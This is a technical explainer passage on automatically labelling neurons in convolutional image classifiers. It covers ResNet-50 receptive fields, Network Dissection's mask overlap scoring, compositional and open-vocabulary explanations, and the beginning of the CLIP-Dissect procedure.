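# Labelling what neurons detect in convolutional vision networks, with and without spatial information

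## Neurons, activation maps and concept labels

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by passing them through a series of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last gives a score to each possible category, such as "sea lion" or "kitchen". The layers in between contain thousands of small pattern detectors, which researchers call neurons. Their patterns are set by training rather than chosen by hand, and it is hard to know afterwards what any one neuron responds to. Neuron labelling is the attempt to give each neuron a short description in words, such as "bicycle wheel" or "chequered", without a person studying it.

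A wrong label can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and has a neuron labelled "lung opacity". If the neuron really responds to markings specific to one hospital, a clinician who relies on the label will trust the model for the wrong reason.

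### From filter to activation map

A convolutional layer detects patterns with filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. Much of the labelling literature uses ResNet-50 as its test case, a network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each filter in its first layer is 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 deep, with one slice each for red, green and blue. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation, row by row, until it has covered the image. Finally, it rescales the results and sets any negative values to zero.

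For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, called the filter's activation map. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 maps. The next layer takes the stack of maps as its input, which is 64 slices deep instead of the image's three.

In this literature, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a filter together with its activation map. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, say in a footnote that they use the word this way because earlier work did, and Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, list "unit", "filter" and "feature" as other names. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* is stricter, using "neuron" for a single position in a single map and "channel" for the whole map. By that definition, ResNet-50's first layer would have 802,816 neurons instead of 64. The looser usage makes sense for labelling because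 a filter has the same weights at every position, so the same label ought to apply at each one.

### One image through ResNet-50

As the image moves through the network, the maps shrink and each value in them depends on more of the image. The area of the image that can affect one value is its receptive field. Its width follows from a short recursion, given here as in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026):

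$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\, s_l$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of the filter, $s_l$ is the number of positions the filter moves at each step, and $j_l$ is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring values in the map. Both $r$ and $j$ start at 1. ResNet-50's first filter is 7 wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, so $r = 1 + 6 \times 1 = 7$ and $j = 2$. The next operation keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and also moves by 2, so $r = 7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ and $j = 4$. Filters of width 1 add nothing to $r$. The following stage contains three filters of width 3, each of which adds $2 \times 4 = 8$ pixels, so $r = 11 + 3 \times 8 = 35$.

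| Stage of ResNet-50 | Map size | Neurons | Pixels between neighbouring values | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| Layer 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 35 |
| Layer 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 91 |
| Layer 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 267 |
| Layer 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 427 |

The stage names and receptive fields are those of torchvision, the software library whose copy of ResNet-50 Oikarinen and Weng labelled. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives 483 pixels for the final receptive field of a different implementation. The figures differ because the two versions halve the maps at slightly different points. In torchvision, the first wide filter of each later stage still works on the finer grid and so adds fewer pixels. In both versions, the final receptive field is wider than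 the image.

The table lists two quantities that limit how precisely a layer can locate a pattern. The distance between values sets the resolution of the map, and the receptive field sets how far away the cause of a high value may lie. In the first layer, only a patch 7 pixels wide can cause a high value, so a neuron there can respond to an edge or a spot of red but hardly to a face. *Size Matters* (2021) accordingly describes the receptive field as an upper bound on the size of the patterns a layer can detect. In Layer 4, the map has only 49 values, 32 pixels apart, and the receptive field of the central one covers the entire image.

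In practice the blur is less severe than that, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field can affect the value through more routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured the curve for torchvision's ResNet-50. They averaged the central value of the Layer 4 maps over all channels, computed how strongly each pixel affected that average, and then averaged the positive effects over a set of bird photographs. They fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. Roughly two thirds of the influence along each axis therefore comes from a strip about 130 pixels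 wide, which is more than half the width of the image.

A Layer 4 map is probably precise enough to place a dog on the left of a picture, but not to separate its collar from its neck. Kim and colleagues averaged over channels, so individual neurons may be more or less precise than this. Using a deeper network changes little. ResNet-152 has a theoretical receptive field of 1,451 pixels, but its measured curve is about as wide as ResNet-50's.

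### Kinds of concept

A label names a concept. Concepts are usually sorted into the six kinds used in Broden, the annotated image collection from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Network Dissection was the first automatic labelling method, and it matches activation maps to hand-drawn masks.

| Kind | Labels in Broden | Example of a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | Responds wherever the image is red (invented) |
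| Texture | 47 | "Chequered", in a network that classifies scenes |
| Material | 32 | Responds to wood, in a floor or a door alike (invented) |
| Part | 234 | Bicycle wheels, in a network that classifies objects |
| Object | 584 | Table lamps, in a network that classifies scenes |
| Scene | 468 | "Nursery", in ResNet-50 |

Bau and colleagues show the texture, part and object neurons, and CLIP-Dissect produced the label "nursery". Colours, textures and simple patterns are low-level concepts. They dominate the early layers, as expected given the small receptive fields there. In AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more objects and parts in the fifth. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post about the Distill article, describes a similar build-up in another network, from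 edges to textures to patterns to parts of objects.

Low-level concepts have received less attention recently. Ji and colleagues argue that these concepts add little to human understanding of a network, and note that research has moved towards the layer just before the output. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) also focus on deep layers, which they consider the ones that matter for safety audits.

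The boundaries between kinds of concept are not always clear. Human annotators labelled one neuron "windows", while Bau and colleagues' algorithm labelled it "chequered". Both labels can fit the same pictures, because a façade full of windows is also a chequered surface. People labelled another neuron "horizontal lines", and the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk".

### Labelling by hand

Before there were automatic methods, people labelled neurons by looking at images. The simplest approach is to run a large collection of images through the network, select the neuron's top images (those to which it responds most strongly) and guess what they have in common. The alternative is to synthesise an image with a program that starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's response, until a pattern emerges that a person can try to name.

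Manual inspection gives high-quality explanations, as Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge, but it is laborious. The five rows of the ResNet-50 table alone contain 3,904 neurons, and someone would have to start again with every newly trained network. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, synthesising images by optimising pixels directly often produces "unrealistic, hard-to-interpret images". Bau and colleagues object more fundamentally that a visualisation turns the network into more images, which somebody still has to interpret.

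People also disagree about what a neuron detects. When Bau and colleagues showed human-written labels to a second group of raters, the raters accepted 82% of them in AlexNet's first layer, 76% in its second and 91% in its fifth. Those figures cover only neurons that an earlier group had found interpretable, so agreement across all neurons would presumably be lower. Hand labelling is a useful but imperfect reference, and it is weaker for shapes and textures than for objects.

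### The task, stated formally

Automatic labelling replaces the person with a search. It needs a probing set $D$, the images shown to the network, and a concept set $C$, the words or phrases from which to choose. Yan and colleagues treat both the neuron and the concept as functions of an image $x$: $f(x)$ is the neuron's response, and $c(x)$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the concept is present. The label is then

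$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D)$$

that is, the concept whose presence across the probing set best matches the neuron's response, by some measure of similarity.

A toy example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the search. The probing set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to the first three, so its responses are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept "dog" has the scores (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "pet" has (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Let the similarity be intersection over union (IoU), which here is the number of images where the neuron responds and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. "Dog" gets 2/3, "cat" 1/3, "animal" 3/6 and "pet" 3/3, so the neuron is labelled "pet".

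Every method has to settle three things before it can run this search:

- **How to represent the response.** For a convolutional neuron $f(x)$ is a map, not a number. A method can keep the map and work pixel by pixel, or it can pool, which means reducing the map to one number, usually its mean or its maximum. Pooling makes the comparison simple and discards the position of the response. It remains common: *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) still averages each ResNet-50 map.
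- **Where the concept scores come from.** They can come from human annotations, from a model that estimates whether a concept is present, or from images that a generator makes to order, in which case the prompt serves as the label.
- **How to compare the two.** IoU is one option and correlation is another. The choice matters even in the toy case. If the measure is the share of the neuron's active images that contain the concept, "animal" scores as well as "pet".

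Oikarinen and colleagues wrote this list for methods that test labels, but it describes methods that produce labels equally well. Their version includes the probing set as a fourth item.

The search can only return words in the concept set, and it can only identify a neuron's pattern if that pattern appears in the probing set. Yan and colleagues also calculated how much error a finite probing set can introduce. Suppose the measure is accuracy (the share of images on which neuron and concept agree), with 20,000 candidate words and 50,000 images drawn at random. Their formula then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chosen word scores within about 0.023 of the best word available. For IoU, the sample includes only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 500 such images, the margin widens to about 0.23, which is a weak guarantee. This problem affects rare, fine-grained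 concepts most.

### CLIP and open vocabularies

Many recent methods take their concept scores from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and one that does the same for a text. Training on large numbers of images with accompanying text pushes the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of the word "nursery" serves as a score for how well the word fits the image.

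This means labelling no longer needs annotated datasets. The concept set can include any word or phrase (an open vocabulary), and the probing set can be any collection of images. Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 common English words as concepts. However, CLIP used in this way gives one score for a whole image, so it does not indicate where in the image the concept is.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

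One concept is often not enough to describe a neuron, although the formal statement assumes that it is. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that may respond to several unrelated concepts. A search that returns only the best match will report one of these concepts and omit the others. Some methods therefore allow combinations such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums such as three parts dog to two parts cat.

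It can be hard to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic or responds to a single thing that has no common name. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to horses and dogs, and one that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe both as generalisations. That seems right for horses and dogs, which share much of their anatomy. The ellipsoids and jets could be two separate meanings or a single one, such as "pale, smooth and elongated", and either label would fit the neuron's top images.

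## Labelling a neuron by overlap with pixel masks

The most direct way to use a whole activation map is to compare it with a pixel mask showing where each concept lies in the image. Network Dissection scores each neuron on how well its strongest responses overlap with each concept's mask, and names the neuron after the concept that scores best. Later methods changed the form of the labels, the thresholds and the source of the masks, but kept this comparison.

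### Broden's masks

Broden supplies both the probing set and the concept set. Bau and colleagues built it by combining five annotated image collections. They merged synonyms, dropped words for position such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least 10 images. The final set has 1,197 concepts. (The counts by kind given earlier add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind.) A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel marked "left front cat leg" in its source collection counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

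Masks locate some kinds of concept more precisely than others. Objects, parts and materials have outlines that are accurate to the pixel. For colours, a program gave every pixel one of eleven names. Textures and scenes have only labels for whole images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, confirms this.

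Network Dissection labels textures and scenes for whole images, so the mask for "striped" covers either every pixel of an image or none. Its overlap with a neuron is the number of active pixels in striped images, and scrambling the active pixels within each image would not change the score. For textures and scenes, the method therefore reduces each map to one number, the size of the active area. It uses position only for colours, materials, parts and objects.

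### From activation map to label

The procedure for one neuron $k$ has six steps:

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and store the neuron's activation map for each. This needs no training.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the neuron's responses exceed, counting every position in every map. This is the threshold $T_k$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks. Each original value goes at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the nearest values) fills the gaps.
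4. Mark every pixel whose enlarged value is at least $T_k$ as active. This gives the neuron's own mask, $M_k(x)$, for each image $x$.
5. Compare that mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using the formula below.
6. Choose the concept with the highest score, and count the neuron as a detector of it only if the score is above 0.04.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

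The sums run over images that have at least one label of the same kind as $c$. For a texture, that means images with a texture label.

Only the top 0.5% of a neuron's values across all images pass the activation threshold. A Layer 4 map in ResNet-50 has 49 values, so on average about a quarter of one value passes per image. A neuron there can therefore be active in at most about one image in four, and the method ignores all its weaker responses.

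For example, a neuron might be active on 1,000 pixels in total. Stripes cover 3,000 pixels and share 600 with the neuron, so the IoU is 600 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 600) = 0.18. Zebras cover 5,000 pixels and share 450 with the neuron, so the IoU is 450 / 5,550 = 0.08. Both scores pass the cut-off, and the neuron is labelled "stripes" because that score is higher.

This assumes that the annotators outlined the stripes. If they instead marked the whole of every picture containing stripes, the mask would grow to 12,000 pixels, of which 700 are active. The score for stripes would fall to 0.06 and the label would become "zebra", although the neuron and the images are unchanged. The error is small when the texture fills the picture and grows with the amount of background.

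### What the thresholds rule out

The activation threshold and the IoU cut-off together exclude some concepts before the search begins. Let $a$ be the share of pixels on which the neuron is active and $c$ the share that the concept covers. The best possible case is that the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}$$

For this to exceed 0.04, the concept must cover more than $a/25$ and less than $25a$. If the formula ran over all pixels, $a$ would be about 0.5% (interpolation changes it slightly), and a concept covering more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels could never pass. For example, if sky filled 15% of the pixels, a neuron that responded only to sky would score at most 0.5 / 15 = 0.033, so it would not count as a sky detector.

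Restricting the comparison to images with the same kind of label changes these limits, because a neuron may be active on more or less than 0.5% of that subset. This can raise the limit for textures. If each texture image has one of the 47 labels, an average texture covers 2.1% of the subset's pixels. A neuron active on 0.5% of the subset's pixels can score up to 0.24, and one active on 2% can score up to 0.94.

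Colours do not benefit in this way, because every pixel in every image has a colour name. There are eleven colours, so each covers 9.1% of the pixels on average. Even a perfect detector of a colour that size scores at most 0.5 / 9.1 = 0.055, and a neuron misses the cut-off if more than about a quarter of its active pixels have some other colour. No neuron can reach the cut-off for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of Broden. A low score for a colour can therefore be due to the size of the mask rather than a poor match.

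The restriction also leads the method to compare scores that are not strictly comparable. It computes the score for "striped" on texture images and the score for "zebra" on images with labelled objects, then picks the label with the higher score.

For concepts of a suitable size, however, the cut-off is lenient. If a concept covers as many pixels as the neuron, an overlap of 7.7% is enough to reach 0.04. More than nine tenths of the neuron's strongest responses can then lie outside the concept that names it. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and report that the ranking of networks stays the same at other values. This supports the ranking but does not make an individual label more reliable.

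### What Network Dissection found

The clearest results by layer come from AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that human raters found interpretable and grouped them by kind of concept. They also asked raters whether Network Dissection's label described most of each neuron's top image patches.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
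| Interpretable neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Material or scene | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Approval of labels, all kinds | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Approval of labels, textures | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |

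Neurons that detect colours or textures make up 96% of the interpretable neurons in the first layer and 18% in the fifth, which fits the familiar progression from simple patterns to objects. But the fourth layer has the most texture neurons, nearly four times as many as the first, so a method that handles textures badly will mislabel neurons well beyond the early layers.

Network Dissection labels texture neurons badly. In the fifth layer, raters approved 39% of its texture labels but 96% of the labels that people had written for texture neurons, so the patterns could be named. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor results in the first layer to Broden's limited range of colours and textures. Whole-image texture masks probably also contribute, though neither paper tests the two causes separately.

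Labelling single neurons makes sense only if single neurons have meanings of their own. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, which contain exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on such mixtures, the network classified scenes almost as accurately as it did without mixing (51.7% against 51.9%). The original neurons are thus easier to name than random mixtures, but the network can classify scenes about equally well with either.

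Training also affects what the neurons detect. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

In one experiment in the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes and tracked what its neurons detected. One neuron that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls, after being labelled "white" and then "crystalline" during retraining. Of the 117 neurons that changed concept, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and 13 moved to a similar type of object. Many neurons with object labels may therefore respond largely to a simpler pattern that the object has.

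### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A single concept usually covers only a small part of what a neuron responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) applied Network Dissection to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. Each neuron's best concept had an IoU of only 0.059 on average. They proposed labelling neurons with logical formulas that combine several concepts, which they call compositional explanations.

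Each operator acts on the masks pixel by pixel. "A OR B" covers the pixels in either mask, "A AND B" covers those in both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those in A but outside B. In the zebra example, suppose that 1,500 pixels are both stripes and zebra, and that the neuron is active on 400 of them. The possible labels then score as follows:

| Label | Pixels covered | Shared with neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
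| Stripes | 3,000 | 600 | 0.18 |
| Zebra | 5,000 | 450 | 0.08 |
| Stripes OR zebra | 6,500 | 650 | 0.09 |
| Stripes AND zebra | 1,500 | 400 | 0.19 |
| Stripes AND NOT zebra | 1,500 | 200 | 0.09 |

The search picks "stripes AND zebra" by a narrow margin, although the neuron is also active on 200 pixels of stripes that are not part of a zebra. The search can therefore add a condition that the neuron does not need to be active, because doing so slightly increases IoU.

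Trying every formula is impractical, because the 1,105 concepts and three operators that Mu and Andreas used give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. They used beam search instead. The search starts with the 10 best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with each operator, and keeps the 10 highest-scoring formulas. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU to 0.099. Part of that gain is automatic, because the search can still return a shorter formula if no longer one scores higher. Individual cases are more persuasive. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that neuron includes pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17, so "sports field" is clearly a better description than "bullring".

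Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged 40 of the neurons (31%) to be polysemantic and the other 88 to detect a meaningful combination. For 50 of these 88, the words in the formula were related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 10 detected a narrower version of a known concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The remaining 28 neurons responded to something visually coherent that the formula did not name. One was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images show that it detects vertical rails. Broden has no concept for vertical rails, and the subset Mu and Andreas used contains scenes, objects, parts and colours but no textures. The formula for a neuron that detects a pattern can therefore only list things that have the pattern, and a reader who saw only the list might well call the neuron polysemantic.

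Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a combination with a mediocre score at two concepts may become the best when a third is added. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives the first method guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, among formulas that add one new concept at a time. The method separates pixels with one label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, the effect of each operator is known exactly. OR keeps the pixels of both concepts, AND keeps none, and AND NOT keeps those of the first concept. Where labels overlap, the method calculates the highest and lowest possible pixel counts. It can then discard a formula and everything built on it once the formula's highest possible IoU falls below the best already found.

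With this method, La Rosa and Gilpin found that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of beam-search formulas did not have the highest possible IoU. Low-level concepts normally overlap with others, since every labelled object in Broden also has a colour, so these errors are likely in formulas that combine an object with a colour. Even the formula with the highest IoU can be misleading in the same ways as "stripes AND zebra".

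### Using the weaker activations

Both methods use only a neuron's top 0.5% of responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends them to the full range. It uses K-Means clustering to divide the neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, the method marks the pixels whose values fall inside it and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches them. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another can get a separate label for each.

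The original program took more than 60 minutes per search, which was too slow for running five searches per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues cut the time to under 2 minutes. Their program estimates the highest IoU a formula could have from the sizes of the masks and simple rectangles around and inside them, and computes the actual IoU only if the estimate is high enough. It scored an average of 129 formulas per neuron instead of 39,656.

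The ResNet-18 results are a reason for caution about IoU. In the table, "unspecialised" means that the label is one of a few default formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that many neurons share.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest scores and the least informative labels. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got default labels of this sort, so the search returns them when a neuron has learned nothing. The scores are high because the range and the label each cover many pixels. If a neuron's range covers a third of all pixels, a group of colours covers half, and the two are unrelated, they overlap on a sixth of all pixels and the IoU is (1/6) / (1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6) = 0.25. Scores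 from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and averaging over all five makes the method look better than it is.

A colour label on weak activations usually means that the neuron isn't detecting anything in particular. In DenseNet-161, whose layer allows negative activations, values near zero fall in the middle range, and 95% of the labels in that range were unspecialised.

In the higher ranges, La Rosa and colleagues observed what they call progressive specialisation, in which moderate activations match general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and stronger ones match more specific objects. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Moderate activations also tend to surround strong ones in the image. Interpolation must account for some of this, because the enlarged map has to pass through the middle values between a peak and zero.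 A label such as "sky" around an aeroplane may therefore describe the edge of a blurred response rather than a second concept the neuron detects.

That possibility affects how to read La Rosa and colleagues' figure for polysemantic neurons. Counting all five ranges, they judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. Some cases are convincing, such as a neuron labelled "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. But a neuron counted as non-polysemantic only if all its labels were related, which is a demanding test when each neuron has five formulas. La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective and the numbers as indicative.

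### Replacing hand-drawn masks with a segmentation model

All these methods depend on masks, which take a lot of work to draw by hand. A segmentation model, a network that assigns a concept to every pixel of an image, can draw them instead. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced Broden's masks with the output of a segmentation model trained on ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, so they could probe a network with images that had no hand-drawn masks.

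The model had a fixed vocabulary of 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, and no textures. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as parts, to find neurons that respond to one side of an object, and these halves make up about 1,340 of the parts. They also lowered the activation threshold, so that the top 1% of responses counted as active instead of the top 0.5%, and computed IoU over all pixels. By the same reasoning as before, the limits on a concept's size become 0.04% and 25%.

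In VGG-16, another scene classifier, the last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25. One neuron in the last layer got the label "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet when Bau and colleagues used the neuron's peak response to pick out aeroplanes in a different image collection, its accuracy was 85.6%, weighting aeroplanes and other objects equally. A label can therefore be good despite a low IoU, since a neuron may recognise an object without covering all of it.

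Errors in the masks lower the scores further. The segmentation model's mean IoU against human annotations was 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. A neuron that matched the human annotation of an average object exactly could score only about 0.23 against this model's masks.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed the remaining restriction, the fixed vocabulary, by using segmentation models that accept any list of words, mainly CAT-Seg. The user writes the list and divides it into subsets, such as species, colours and parts. The model labels every pixel once for each subset, so a pixel can be both "black footed albatross" and "bird's wing". The search for formulas over five activation ranges then runs as before.

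La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes and 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. For scenes, they compared it with ADE20K's human masks and with a modern fixed-vocabulary segmentation model. The bird photographs had no suitable human masks, so for that comparison they showed the bird classifier ADE20K's images.

They also ran a study with 100 participants, three of whom they excluded for finishing too fast. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated labels for the highest activation range by how many of a label's concepts appeared in the active regions (alignment), how many had the right level of detail (precision) and how many were useful for the network's task (relevance).

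| Network and masks | IoU, lowest range | IoU, highest range | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 0.219 | 0.070 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 0.215 | 0.065 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 0.212 | 0.079 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (ADE20K images) | 0.248 | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 0.388 | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
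| Birds, open vocabulary | 0.357 | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

On scenes, the open-vocabulary masks do about as well as human ones. The differences in IoU are small compared with the variation between neurons (standard deviation 0.044 in the highest range), and participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Each method's IoU is measured against its own masks, which may be wrong, so a higher score means only that the neurons agree better with those masks.

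On birds, the open-vocabulary method has a clear advantage in relevance. The fixed-vocabulary model's vocabulary included "bird" but no species, and all its labels used "bird". In the highest range, its labels covered 67% of the neurons' active pixels on average, but the neurons were active on only 3% of the pixels the labels covered. Participants still gave these labels the best alignment score, presumably because every picture contains a bird. Relevance measures whether a label suits the task, not whether it is true of the neuron. Participants saw different neurons for each method, so some of the differences between methods may come from the neurons.

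Running the bird classifier on ADE20K's images produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin call these hallucinations, because the network never learned about pool tables. But an overlap that high means that the neuron does respond to pool tables, perhaps because it detects flat green surfaces, which are also a common background for birds. If so, the label is wrong only because it names the object instead of the colour or texture.

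### Where human and model masks disagree

For the scene classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin measured the percentage of concepts that the open-vocabulary labels shared with the labels from human masks. From the lowest activation range to the highest, it was 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56%. Agreement is high in the ranges where most labels are defaults and lowest in the highest activation range, which is the one people usually care about.

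Some of the disagreement is harmless. One neuron is labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's. To estimate how common this is, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and checked how often the mismatched concepts appeared in the same images. Differences in level of detail affected 12% of concepts. Another 17% were mismatches between concepts that often appear together, and 19% between concepts that seldom or never do. The segmentation model also makes outright mistakes, such as marking vertical tanks as arcade machines.

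Adding a missing word to the vocabulary is easier with generated masks than with hand-drawn ones. One neuron had the label "trade name", but its images appeared to show shops and shop windows, which ADE20K does not list. La Rosa and Gilpin added those words, generated masks for them and got a formula with a higher IoU. The user changes only the list of candidate words, and the search rejects a new word that overlaps less well than the old ones.

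The same flexibility makes part-level labels possible. For the bird classifier, the concept set included parts ("bird's wing"), coloured parts ("blue bird's wing"), shapes of parts ("curved bird's bill") and patterns on parts ("solid bird's breast"). Searching only the species, shapes and colours gives one description of a neuron, and searching only the parts gives another. In one example, the combined search gave the highest IoU, but the separate searches showed that the neuron's activations also align with specific parts. A separate search can therefore find part labels that would otherwise be passed over because a whole-bird label has a higher IoU. These labels need some caution, because the search always returns a best part, even for a neuron that responds to the bird as a whole.

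The "open vocabulary" is limited in practice because the segmentation model must hold a score for every concept at every pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin note that this makes a list of 10,000 common words impractical. The model must also give each pixel a concept from each subset, so it often uses a wrong word when the right one is missing. Adding "background" and "other" to the concepts helps with some models. Labelling the bird classifier took about eight days on one graphics card.

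The most serious weakness concerns patterns. La Rosa and Gilpin found neurons that received unrelated labels from human and model masks. The images shared an obvious pattern, but the concept set had no word for it. Adding the word may not be enough, because segmentation models learn mostly from objects and other tangible things such as sky and trees. Many also place each concept in a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a …", which suits "tree" better than "chequered". When La Rosa and Gilpin tried phrases better suited to neurons, both the masks and the labels got worse, because the models had been tuned to the original wording.

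## Labelling a neuron from whole-image scores

Oikarinen and Weng did without pixel masks in CLIP-Dissect because masks are expensive to draw and limit the possible labels to concepts that someone has already outlined. Segmentation models only partly solved these problems at the time. The model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 was itself trained on dense annotations, and La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary masks came three years after CLIP-Dissect.

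Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) add in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* that mask methods suit mainly convolutional neurons and need a lot of computation. Both groups ignore position and compare neurons with concepts using one number per image for the neuron and one for the concept.

### CLIP-Dissect step by step

CLIP-Dissect takes a network, an unlabelled probing set and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, sometimes adding Broden's images without their masks. The method then has three steps:

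1. CLIP scores every word against every image by taking the inner product of their embeddings (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The scores form a matrix $P$, with a row for each image and a column for each word. For 50,000 images and 20,000 words, it has a billion entries.
2. The network processes the same images. For each neuron $k$, the program averages each activation map to one number and collects the averages in an activation vector $q_k$, with one entry per image. In ResNet-50's Layer 1 each average replaces 3,136 values, and in Layer 4 it replaces 49.
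3. A similarity function compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$. The neuron gets the word whose column is most similar.

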